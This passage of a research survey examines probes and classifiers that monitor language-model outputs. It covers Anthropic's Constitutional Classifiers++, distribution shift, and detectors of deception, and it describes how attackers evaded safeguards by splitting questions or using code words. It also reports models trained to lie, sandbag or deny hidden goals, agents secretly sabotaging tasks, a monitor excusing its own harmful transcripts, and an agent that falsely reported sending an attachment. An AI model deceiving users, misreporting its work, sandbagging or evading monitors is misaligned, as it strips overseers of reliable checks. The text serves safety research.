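The harmful test prompts included about 2,500 that people had written to attack an earlier safeguard. Those people did not know about the probes, so they were not trying to evade them. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a two-stage system may create a new vulnerability, since attackers only need to get the weaker stage to classify a harmful prompt as harmless.

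### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic later tested a complete system of this kind against people trying to break it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes its predecessor, which used one classifier to check prompts and another to check the output as the model wrote it. The predecessor added 23% to the computation and refused 0.38% of production traffic.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) identified two ways around the earlier design. An attacker could split a harmful question into pieces, for example across the functions of a computer program, and have the model reassemble it. An attacker could also have the model answer in code words, so that the output looked harmless when a classifier checked it without the prompt. Both attacks tend to make the model less capable. Under two such attacks, Claude Opus 4's score on graduate-level science questions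 fell from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other.

Anthropic built an exchange classifier, which reads the output together with the prompt. The company then reduced the computation the system needed, first by having a small classifier screen all traffic for a larger one, and then by using probes. Outside testers tried to find a single method that would get the model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got more than five answers that were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

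| System | Computation (exchange classifier = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | about 67 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 100 | 8.8 |
| Small classifier, then large one | about 19 | 8.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | under 2.5 | lowest of the four |

These rates rest on small counts. Testers found two serious vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier in 226,000 attempts. At the earlier system's rate, they would have found about four. The probes account for only part of the 40-fold saving in computation. Newer models and more efficient software contributed to the saving in the third row, and adding probes then cut computation by a further factor of eight.

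In the final system, a linear probe scores each exchange during generation. It sends suspicious exchanges to a second stage, which combines the probe's score with a separate classifier's, since the two detect different signs of harm.

Training such a probe is difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange, while the probe has to score every token. An exchange that ends with weapons instructions may begin with harmless chemistry, and the probe should not flag the beginning. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes two remedies. One averages the probe's raw scores over a sliding window of tokens, so that a single odd token can't trigger a flag. The other gives more weight in training to the tokens that best reveal the harm.

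The developers ran the final system on production traffic in shadow mode, in which it scores real conversations without affecting them. It flagged 0.05% of the traffic, or 500 exchanges per million, compared with 3,800 per million for the 2025 system. Some of those flags will have been correct, so the system would wrongly refuse less than 0.05% of harmless exchanges.

Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking this system, and none found a method that got answers to all eight questions in detail comparable to an unprotected model's. No one found such a method for the version without probes during its own bounty programme either, but experts outside the programme did, with much effort and automated tools. Surviving a bounty programme is therefore good evidence that a system is hard to break, but not that it can't be broken.

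### Blocking instead of choosing

Anthropic's classifiers block or escalate what they flag, and Kramár and colleagues describe Gemini probes that screen requests. Neither system uses its scores to pick the safest of several sampled answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* mentions feeding classifier signals into sampling as future work, which suggests Anthropic was not yet doing so when the paper appeared in January 2026.

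Services have practical reasons to block a harmful output rather than select among several candidates. Chat services show text as the model writes it, but a selector must withhold it until all the candidates are finished. Generating several answers also multiplies the main cost of the service. After a successful jailbreak, most of the extra samples would be harmful too, and each would give the filter another chance to make a mistake.

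Selection makes more sense for ordinary prompts that only sometimes lead a model to give a harmful answer. A system could pick the safest of a few answers and refuse if even that one scores badly.

A probe can detect only the kinds of harm that its developers labelled in advance. Jack Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic also runs production monitors based on a more open-ended technique, which translates a model's activations into text. The text could reveal a problem that nobody had trained a probe to find, but Lindsey's team considers these tools too unreliable for now to be a primary defence.

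## How selectors hold up when inputs change

A developer fits a probe to the text available at the time, and users then bring something else. They ask about new subjects, paste in whole codebases, or talk to a newer version of the model. A difference between the data behind a score and the data it meets in use is called distribution shift, and it can cause three separate failures:

- All scores rise or fall together. The ranking is still good, but a fixed threshold is now in the wrong place.
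- The ranking gets worse, because the probe relied on cues that no longer accompany the property.
- The model itself changes and represents the property along a different direction in its activations, so the old weights no longer fit.

### What a drifting threshold does

Suppose a filter's scores for good outputs follow a bell curve, and the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above their average, so the filter flags 1% of good outputs. If the scores of good outputs rise by one standard deviation, the threshold is only 1.33 standard deviations above the new average, and the filter flags 9%. A service with a million harmless requests a day would reject about 92,000 of them instead of 10,000. If the scores of bad outputs fall by one standard deviation, a threshold that used to catch 90% of them catches only 61%.

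This kind of drift doesn't affect best-of-N, because adding the same amount to the score of every candidate for a prompt leaves the same candidate on top. Softmax sampling probabilities also stay the same. But the drift can change the winner in weighted voting, because answers with more votes gain more total weight. In the fence puzzle, the three votes for 9 had a total weight of 2.14 and the four votes for 8 had 1.67. If a shift adds 0.5 to every vote, the totals become 3.64 and 3.67, and the wrong answer, 8, wins.

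A worse ranking harms both selectors and filters. With two candidates, selection loses three quarters of its gain when within-question AUROC falls from 0.9 to 0.6.

Most of the evidence on distribution shift comes from filters that classify prompts, and researchers usually calculate AUROC across all the prompts pooled together. This evidence can show which changes make a probe perform worse, but not how much worse a selector's choices become.

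### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which can look much like ordinary coding and security questions. Their training set had 3,175 prompts, almost all short. For the long-context tests, they added entire code repositories to short requests, producing prompts of up to about a million tokens.

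Each probe's threshold was set on separate validation prompts and stayed the same for every test. The weighted error in the last column counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

| Method | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 6.18% |
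| Linear probe, moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 5.35% |
| Attention in rolling windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe, long prompts in training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 2.04% |

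The first three probes fail because of how they combine token scores. A few harmful tokens hardly change an average over 900,000 tokens. An attention probe gives important tokens more weight, but its weights must add up to one. Suppose each of ten harmful tokens gets 1,000 times the weight of a harmless one. Together, the ten get 91% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but only 1.1% in a prompt of 900,000.

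Using the highest score avoids this dilution, but each extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens triggers the filter 0.1% of the time, and a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens triggers it 59% of the time. The moving average, which did well in Cunningham and colleagues' tests on biological weapons, has the same weakness. Besides the long harmless prompts, it flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

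MultiMax, one of the new designs, gives each token several scores, one from each of H learned weight vectors v_h. It takes the highest value of each score across the prompt and adds them up:

score = Σ_h max_j (v_h · y_j)

Here y_j is the activation of token j after a small neural network has processed it. For further tests, Kramár and colleagues chose a compromise that slides a ten-token window along the prompt, takes an attention-weighted average inside each window, and returns the highest average. This reduces the influence of a single odd token and keeps the rest of the prompt from diluting a harmful passage.

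AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, searched about 2,500 probe designs. Its best design had a weighted error of 2.53%, statistically indistinguishable from that of the rolling windows. The search scored designs partly on long prompts, so long context differed less from the inputs used to develop this design than from those used for the others.

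Testing without a distribution shift would have led to the wrong choice of design. The plain attention probe missed 88% of long attacks, but on public classification datasets where training and test examples were alike, it did as well as any other design, with a median AUROC of 0.98.

Adding long prompts to the training data almost fixed the attention probe, but it made training 22 times as expensive because the activations no longer fit into the chips' memory. The rolling windows worked nearly as well without that expense. Neither method solved the problem of multi-turn attacks, in which a conversation becomes harmful over several messages. The training set contained only 41 such attacks, and the four probes with the lowest weighted error still missed 22% to 32% of multi-turn attacks. Kramár and colleagues conclude that a probe needs both a suitable design and varied training data to generalise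 broadly.

A second classifier can correct some of the probe's remaining errors. In the cascade, the probe decides alone when its score is very low or very high, and passes all other prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Passing on 8% of prompts gave a lower error than either classifier alone, and a cheaper setting still had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. However, the error bars are wide, and attacks that the probe scores as clearly harmless still get through. Language models can also do poorly on long inputs. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 55% of the long attacks.

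Deliberate evasion remained a problem for every method. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the attacks as part of a story, the rolling-window probe missed 42% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

### From synthetic training data to real conversations

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues) tested how probes handle a shift from synthetic to mostly real text. GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 training examples, some high-stakes (a poor answer could cause real harm) and some low-stakes. To stop the probes from relying on words such as "emergency" or "trivial", the researchers trained a classifier on word counts alone and removed the examples it classified most confidently. They then trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B's activations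 and tested them on six outside datasets, including medical transcripts, tool-use tasks and attempts to provoke harmful answers.

The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best one caught 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language-model classifier. Training on 32 additional labelled examples from the target data raised the average AUROC to 0.94, and 256 examples raised it above 0.97, higher than any of the language models. The shift had therefore lowered the probes' ranking quality, and a small number of labels from the new setting restored it.

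Mean and attention pooling did well here, and taking the highest token or window did worse, which is the reverse of the Gemini result. How much is at stake usually depends on the whole conversation, whereas an attack can be one sentence in a codebase. The pooling rule therefore has to suit the property being detected as well as the length of the text.

Some surface cues survived the word filter. The probe classified a message about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, but classified it as low-stakes when the researchers removed the word "emergency". McKenzie and colleagues also found that the probe's scores consistently underestimated the stakes, which affects any fixed threshold. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so the probe may partly reproduce the way GPT-4o labels high stakes. Human annotators agreed with 87% of the labels.

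### Surface patterns in safety probes

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, make the strongest case that safety probes detect wording instead of harm. They trained classifiers on the activations of seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models to separate harmful requests from ordinary instructions. The classifiers were about 99% accurate or better on new prompts from the training datasets, but they caught between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and AdvBench, two datasets they were not trained on.

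Several controls point to wording as the cause:

- A classifier that counts short word sequences mostly exceeded 95% accuracy on the original datasets, so separating them doesn't require understanding harm.
- GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each request but kept its form, for instance by changing "bomb" to "bread" in a request for instructions. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions.
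- After GPT-4o also rephrased the harmless versions, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly.
- The probes flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless but alarming prompts.

The three tested models correctly classified at least 96% of the prompts in each dataset when asked directly. They could evidently recognise harm, but the probes did not capture this ability.

These experiments measure accuracy at a fixed threshold. That accuracy can fall because the right threshold has moved or because the probe no longer ranks harmful requests above harmless ones. A probe could miss almost every HarmBench request and still score most of them above harmless ones. Comparing each harmful request's score with the score of its "cleaned" version would separate the two explanations.

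Studies that use AUROC find a smaller loss. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) cites earlier work by Fomin in which AUROC fell by 8 to 16 points when the test data came from a dataset left out of training. David and Fomin reduce this loss by adding a short instruction after the user's message that asks the model to classify it. The probe reads the activations there, and the system then discards the instruction. In tests that left out each of 13 benchmarks in turn, this raised average AUROC on the left-out datasets by 3.8 points for Llama, 3.2 for Gemma and 0.6 for Qwen. Asking for the meaningless labels A and B improved the ranking about as much as asking for "malicious" or "benign", so trigger words in the instruction don't explain the gain.

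Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tests both how well probes rank prompts by harmfulness and whether a fixed threshold still works on new prompts. The probes were trained on XSTest, which pairs questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?" with questions about killing a person. When tested on types of question absent from training, they reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93, while the best classifier that saw only the text reached 0.73. On prompts from OR-Bench, a different benchmark, the probes fell to between 0.67 and 0.84 and the text classifier to 0.64. The threshold transferred less well than the ranking. When set to catch 90% of the harmful XSTest prompts, it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic ones in OR-Bench, and only 34% even with the probe whose AUROC was 0.84.

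Probes for correct answers also have a mixed record. HSRM transferred from easier to harder mathematics, but Orgad and colleagues' probes often failed to transfer between tasks that need different skills. Armstrong and colleagues found nearly perpendicular directions for different tasks. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), probes trained on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, reached 67.8% accuracy on GPQA-Diamond with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Further training on 19 GPQA questions made no difference. However, both tests offer four answer options, and 19 questions are too few to show how well a probe trained fully on GPQA would do.

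### When the model changes

A provider may update the model without changing the probe. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested probes for four properties of prompts on two models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters. The updates were quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision; LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights; and QLoRA, which does the same on a quantised model.

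| Update | Median change in AUROC | Probes that lost at least 0.05 | Probes that fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | −0.002 to −0.006 | 2% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

Detection at a strict threshold can fall more than AUROC does. For probes that detect harmful prompts, the median AUROC fell by 0.024 across all updates, but the share of harmful prompts caught at a 1% false positive rate fell by ten percentage points. The drop also depends on what the probe detects. After updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 for 57% of the probes for personal information, compared with 8% of those trained on XSTest.

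Selectors work from the model's answers, and probes on answers may be more fragile than probes on prompts. In a check of 12 cases, probes on answers lost 0.082, compared with 0.030 for probes on prompts.

Probes retrained on the updated model recovered 98% of the lost AUROC in the median case, so the information was usually still in the activations but encoded differently. Duan also found a way to repair the old probe without labels, by running the same prompts through both versions of the model and fitting a matrix A that maps the new activations back to the old ones. The old probe then scores A · h instead of the new activation h. This recovered at least half of the lost AUROC, or brought AUROC back above 0.70, in all 111 cases that needed repair.

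Tsatsos tested probes for harmful requests under much heavier training and found that a probe fitted to a base model worked about as well on its chat version and on a version trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027, even though the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°. A linear probe uses only the part of an activation that lies along its weights, so some of the rotation doesn't affect it. This fits Duan's results, in which the XSTest probes were also the most stable. But the threshold still drifted, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but dangerous-sounding OR-Bench prompts on the original models and 38% to 68% on the reasoning versions.

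How well a probe holds up may also depend on the position it reads. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that probes for a text's authorship carried over from base to finished models with little loss when they read the text itself, but less well when they read the position where the model forms its answer. A selector that reads only the last token may therefore need refitting sooner than one that reads the whole answer.

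Moving a probe to an unrelated model requires a map between the two models' activations. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, fitted a rotation for each of 30 pairs of models, using 600 unlabelled sentences. Probes for properties of the prompt kept 94% to 99.5% of their AUROC above chance. Probes for whether a statement is true, the task closest to a selector's, kept 86%. The AUROC of the sycophancy probe, which predicts whether the model will change its answer to agree with the user, fell from 0.82 to 0.62. Different models often change their answers on different prompts, so the original model's labels were partly wrong for the new one. Simple probes based on the difference between two class averages transferred better than fitted ones in several tests, including sycophancy, where their AUROC fell only from 0.78 to 0.71.

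There is little direct evidence on how selectors hold up when a model is switched to thinking mode. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that probes for five hidden concepts carried over well between several conditions, including one labelled as thinking. But those models had been trained to hold a concept, which is much simpler than judging an answer. The thousands of extra tokens in a thinking trace can create the same pooling problem as a long prompt. This is another reason to score only the final answer, as Li and Zhu's results suggested.

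### Checks for each failure

The quickest sign of a drifting threshold is a change in the share of harmless requests that a filter flags. A filter set to flag 1% of them should flag about 5 in 500, but after the shift in the first example it would flag about 46. The requests have to come from the service itself, because a threshold set on one dataset may not suit another. Alpman and Altun found that a threshold set for 5% false alarms on another dataset's harmless prompts produced too many false alarms on XSTest. Someone also has to read a sample of the flagged requests, since a real rise in attacks also raises the rate.

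To test whether a probe still ranks outputs well on new tasks, a developer can train it on all tasks but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each task. Holding out individual questions is not enough, because the training data still includes the format and vocabulary of every task. A text classifier trained on the same split shows how much of the probe's performance can be explained by wording. Pairs of outputs that differ only in the relevant fact, such as a correct solution and a copy with one wrong step, test more directly whether the probe relies on wording.

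Within-question AUROC on fresh samples is the decisive measurement for a selector. The developer draws new candidate pools from the current model, at the temperature and pool size in use, and labels the answers. Testing on old answers can miss a problem because a new model makes different mistakes. If AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.3 across pools, the average over 100 pools that contain both good and bad answers has a standard error of 0.03. That is precise enough to detect a fall from 0.9 to 0.8, but not a fall of 0.02.

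If the fresh AUROC is low, the developer can run the old labelled answers through the updated model and score them with the old probe. If the probe ranks them poorly, the representation has shifted, and Duan's map or refitting the probe may correct this. If it still ranks them well, the problem is the new questions or new kinds of error, and the probe needs labelled examples of them. If a probe retrained on those examples still ranks new answers no better than chance, the developer has reason to change the layer, the pooling rule or the selector itself.

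## Whether a selector would catch deceptive outputs

Most research on lie detection defines a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false. Researchers infer that a model believes an answer if it keeps giving that answer when nothing in the prompt favours another.

A model lies if it works out that the fence from the first section needs 9 posts but tells the user 8 because its instructions reward low estimates. If it answers 8 because it forgot the last post, it has made an honest mistake, but the two answers can match word for word.

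The scores in earlier sections are meant to detect mistakes. Confidence scores measure how predictable the text is, and a false answer can be very predictable once the model has settled on it. The wrong answers used to train correctness probes come mostly from ignorance or faulty reasoning, so the training doesn't cover cases where a model has the right answer but states another. The training data also has no labels for what a model says about itself, such as its goals or the steps it took.

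Selecting for apparent success can favour lies. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to forward a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user this. Another created a text file, gave it the original filename, emailed it and reported that it had sent the label. The dishonest run got the higher task-completion score, so a selector using that score would have chosen it.

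### The Apollo probes

Work on detecting lies from activations usually starts with a set of linear probes from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained these probes to recognise an intention to deceive. The training data pair simple facts with an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person. The response is the same under both instructions ("The blue whale is the..."), and the probe uses only tokens from before the fact is complete, so it can't rely on whether the statement is true and has to detect what the instruction changed in the activations.

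A response's score is the average of the probe's scores on its tokens. On tests such as detecting when a model conceals insider trading, the probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of unrelated chat responses, they caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses in the tests.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce this detection rate on a set of role-playing scenarios only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the probe classifies a response by its average score. Setting the threshold from response averages instead lowered the share of deceptive responses caught from 96% to 73%. This correction affects a filter, which uses the threshold, but not a selector, which uses only the probe's ranking of responses.

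A selector that uses a deception probe may also reject outputs that are not deceptive. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) note in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that these probes often flag fiction and role-play. A system that used one to choose among drafts of a story might return the least inventive draft.

### Prompted lies and trained lies

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested whether detectors that work on models told to lie also work on models trained to lie. They compared four:

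- The Apollo probe.
- The Did-You-Lie probe, which reads the activations at the token where the model answers yes or no to a follow-up question asking whether it lied.
- The Unrelated Questions classifier, which uses only token probabilities. It asks the model 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with its response, and looks for a pattern in how strongly the model favours yes over no.
- A judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the model's reasoning and its answer but not the system prompt.

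For the prompted lies, the researchers took trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They added system prompts that led the model to answer honestly or to lie, for example through pressure, role-play or a direct instruction. Across 31 open-weight models of 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

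The trained lies came from 13 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show a bad behaviour. They covered seven kinds of hidden behaviour and were built on two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. Models of one kind treat every user as female and deny knowing the user's gender when asked. Models of another kind deliberately get maths questions wrong if the questions are in English. The researchers made the organisms by running the original model with a system prompt describing the behaviour, having another model tidy the transcripts, and fine-tuning on the tidied transcripts with the system prompt removed.

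A model trained to call the sky green may not be lying, because it may have come to believe the claim or learned to repeat it by reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of earlier model organisms and found limited evidence that most held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. For their own model organisms, they kept only transcripts in which the reasoning stated the belief. They also tested the belief on new tasks, such as translating a user's sentence into French, where word endings can depend on the speaker's gender. The organisms with a belief about the user's gender acted on it in 60% of these cases on the older Qwen model and 78% on the newer one.

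The table gives median results on both kinds of lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
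| Unrelated Questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies, but the test favoured it. The judge read the reasoning in each transcript, and the researchers had selected transcripts where that reasoning revealed the model's belief. On prompted lies by Llama 3.3 70B and older Gemma models, which write no reasoning, the judge's balanced accuracy was only 0.52 to 0.60.

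The Apollo probe fell to 0.52 partly because its threshold, set on ordinary chat, was in the wrong place. Its AUROC of 0.75 means that it still scored lies higher than honest answers three times out of four, and a selector could use that ranking. But the AUROC compares answers to different questions, such as whether the model knows the user's gender and whether it knows their age, while a selector would compare several answers to the same question.

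To find out what caused the drop, Cooney and colleagues gave the system prompts for the gender behaviour to a Qwen model that had not been fine-tuned. The Apollo probe and the Unrelated Questions classifier again performed at chance, so they seem unsuited to this kind of lie however it arises. The Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.85, which suggests fine-tuning caused its lower score on the fine-tuned model.

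Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, but might help as one auditing tool among several. All 13 organisms come from two closely related models, and lies that emerge in ordinary training may look different inside a model from deliberately instilled lies.

### Larger probes and more varied lies

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results on some of the same organisms. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, about half of which contain a falsehood that the conversation exposes, such as an assistant misreporting the result of a tool call. Their largest design, the axial probe, is a transformer with 7 to 8 million parameters that reads six of the model's layers at every token of the last exchange.

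For most tests, they also added a follow-up question after the response, such as "Did you respond truthfully?" They scored the transcript once with the answer "Yes." and once with "No.", and used the difference between the scores. This removes any effect of topic or style that is the same in both scores.

The probes did well at catching sabotage by agents. In SHADE-Arena, an agent carries out an ordinary task while secretly pursuing another assigned by its system prompt. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. At a 1% false positive rate on the largest Qwen model, the share of steps flagged after the sabotage began was 25 to 28 percentage points higher for the best probe than for a monitor based on Kimi K3. The researchers set each detector's threshold on the test data, so detection rates could be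 lower in normal use.

They then tested lies that the text alone can't reveal. Seven of the eight organisms in this test came from Cooney and colleagues, and each denied hidden goals it had as well as goals it didn't have. The axial probe separated the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.90 to 1.00 on five organisms, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender organisms, and 0.63 on the one that fails maths questions.

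Two details weaken this as evidence for probes. The probe's median AUROC was 0.908, but simply measuring how strongly the model's output probabilities favoured admitting over denying a lie gave 0.913. Hollinsworth and colleagues also kept only the lies that a monitor could recognise from the reasoning, and only the honest denials that it did not flag. The probe had no access to that reasoning, but leaving out ambiguous cases probably made the task easier.

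The eighth organism shows how even a very good probe can miss a false answer. This model steers enterprise customers towards renting from a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denies doing so. When its system prompt said the user was an enterprise customer, the probe caught 94% of the false denials at a 2% false positive rate. When the prompt said the user was on the free tier, where the model behaves normally, the model gave the same denial and the probe caught only 2%. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't believe it has the goal when dealing with free-tier users. If so, the probe would be correct not to flag the denial as a lie, but the user would still get a false answer about what the model does.

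### Each kind of lie may need its own probe

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 variants of the Apollo probe on Gemma 2 9B. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions accounted for 71% of the variation in the probes' performance, while the choice of layer accounted for less than 3%. The table shows results on ten deception datasets.

| Probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original Apollo instructions | 0.689 on average |
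| Best single alternative | 0.721 on average |
| Best targeted probe for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 on average |
| Probe trained on the dataset itself | at least 0.993 on nine of ten |

The third row overstates what a developer could achieve, because the researchers picked each winner by its result on the test data. In tests on synthetic data, matching the probe to a type of lie known in advance also often helped. The last row shows that the activations contain enough information to separate the two classes, though some of that information may be specific to how each dataset was made.

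The original probe had an AUROC of 0.374 on one set of questions from *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which pressures models to contradict what they believe. This means the probe usually rated lies as more honest than truthful answers. EleutherAI, a research group, had the same problem with its entry to Aletheia's Quest, a lie-detection contest held in July 2026. All five linear probes it checked scored significantly below 0.5 on at least one dataset. A reversed score is particularly harmful in a selector because the selector would tend to choose a lie even when an honest answer was available.

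Fine-tuned language models, like small linear probes, can fail to detect kinds of lie they weren't trained on. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied. This raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but it reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds, barely better than asking without fine-tuning. Detectors trained on other lies almost never recognised sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. One exception, a detector trained on models denying that they could draw with text characters, also recognised models that deliberately played chess badly.

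Hopkins and colleagues found that larger models needed no such training. Qwen3-235B reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 when prompted to say whether a transcript contained a lie. Models of all sizes did better when asked about another AI than when asked about themselves.

### What the text already gives away

The deception team at FAR.AI, which also produced *Telling FIBS*, makes a general case for reading internals in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026). The team argues that a model can learn a flat denial as a reflex, but probably has to represent the truth it is hiding to keep a false story consistent across many situations. A probe could read that representation even if the text showed no sign of deception.

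The team also built models to show how text-based monitors can fail. One judged nearly all transcripts accurately but declared its own, which it recognised without any label, safe when they contained help with biological weapons. Another wrote a program that worked only for the one test it had seen and argued that this was acceptable. A small Llama model accepted the program despite a warning about this trick. A linear probe has no goals, so it can't collude with the model it monitors. But the team concedes that probes may generalise less well than language models, which begin with broad knowledge of the world.

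The contest results support that concession. Teams had to detect lies by Qwen, Gemma and Nemotron models with 27 to 120 billion parameters, using either the text alone or the text and the models' internals. EleutherAI's text-only method, based on a judge with 9 billion parameters, had an average AUROC of 0.926 on the validation data. Adding internal signals raised it to 0.945. The combined method still relied mostly on the judge, and used an activation probe only when a transcript involved tools and contained no factual claims to check. The organisers' three baseline probes had average AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.64.

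A judge can detect deceptive outputs well partly because different models know similar things. EleutherAI tested this with 120 trivia questions, half of which Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and half of which it always got wrong. It paired every question with the same reply, saying that the model didn't know the answer. Three judges still separated the false denials from the honest ones with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76, apparently by considering whether they knew the answer themselves. A selector could not use this, because it would be choosing among identical replies to the same question.

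Some evidence for probes also comes from text written by a model other than the one being probed. Zhang and colleagues gave nine models everyday tasks in apps such as email and shopping, with added pressure such as broken tools or conflicting orders from an authority. The share of runs judged deceptive ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 5 to 25% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers couldn't read the activations of these closed models, so they ran Gemini transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on GLM's activations.

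The probe for outright false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught only 18.9% of the deceptive runs (7 of 37) at a 1% false positive rate, 56.8% at 2%, and all of them at 5%. These false positive rates are per turn, and the runs averaged 16 turns, so a 1% rate would flag about 15% of honest runs if false alarms were independent. The probe worked as an external judge because GLM had only the transcript, so its results don't show whether Gemini's own activations would reveal more.

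### How sure the labels are

All these results depend on researchers knowing which outputs are lies. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that anyone has enough reliable examples. They focus mainly on strategic deception, where a system tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something, and they identify three obstacles to labelling it.

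An output can look deliberately deceptive when it isn't, for three reasons. First, the model may be acting on reflex. A stick insect deceives birds without planning to, and a model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may just be responding to the name. Second, the model may be playing a role. A model that follows an instruction to act as a dishonest salesman may have no intention of misleading anyone. Third, a prompt can change what the model believes, so an answer can contradict one it gave elsewhere and still be sincere.

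Most of the studies above define a lie as a statement the model believes is false, which avoids having to prove intent. This definition still requires knowing what the model believes, and it can count harmless statements as lies. In EleutherAI's example, a model says Ankara is in Turkey, announces that it will now give a deceptive answer, and then says Ankara is in Luxembourg.

Labels for the same transcripts can also differ widely. Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review their labels, and about a quarter changed. Cooney and colleagues ran an automated check on one dataset from an earlier benchmark, and it contradicted 34% of the labels that marked an answer as a lie.

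Deception is also harder to identify in a candidate pool because the answers vary by chance. Hopkins and colleagues found that a hint about what the user believes sometimes changed a model's answer at random, towards the user's view or away from it. The eight samples for the fence puzzle gave three different answers, but that doesn't mean five of them were lies. To label such a pool for deception, researchers would have to establish separately what the model believed.

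### The missing experiment

A literature search found no experiment that samples several outputs for one prompt, returns the one a lie detector scores as least deceptive, and measures how often that output is a lie.

Hollinsworth and colleagues came closest to testing whether a selector would catch deceptive outputs. They asked models developed in China 90 politically sensitive questions, sampled multiple answers to each, and had a judge from another company rate how deceptive each answer was. On all but the smallest of six models, their probes separated deceptive from truthful answers with an AUROC of at least 0.98. However, they dropped every answer rated between 10 and 90 out of 100 and pooled the rest across questions, so a probe could get a high AUROC partly by recognising the topics on which a model usually lies. Researchers could use the same data to test a selector by comparing only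 answers to the same question.

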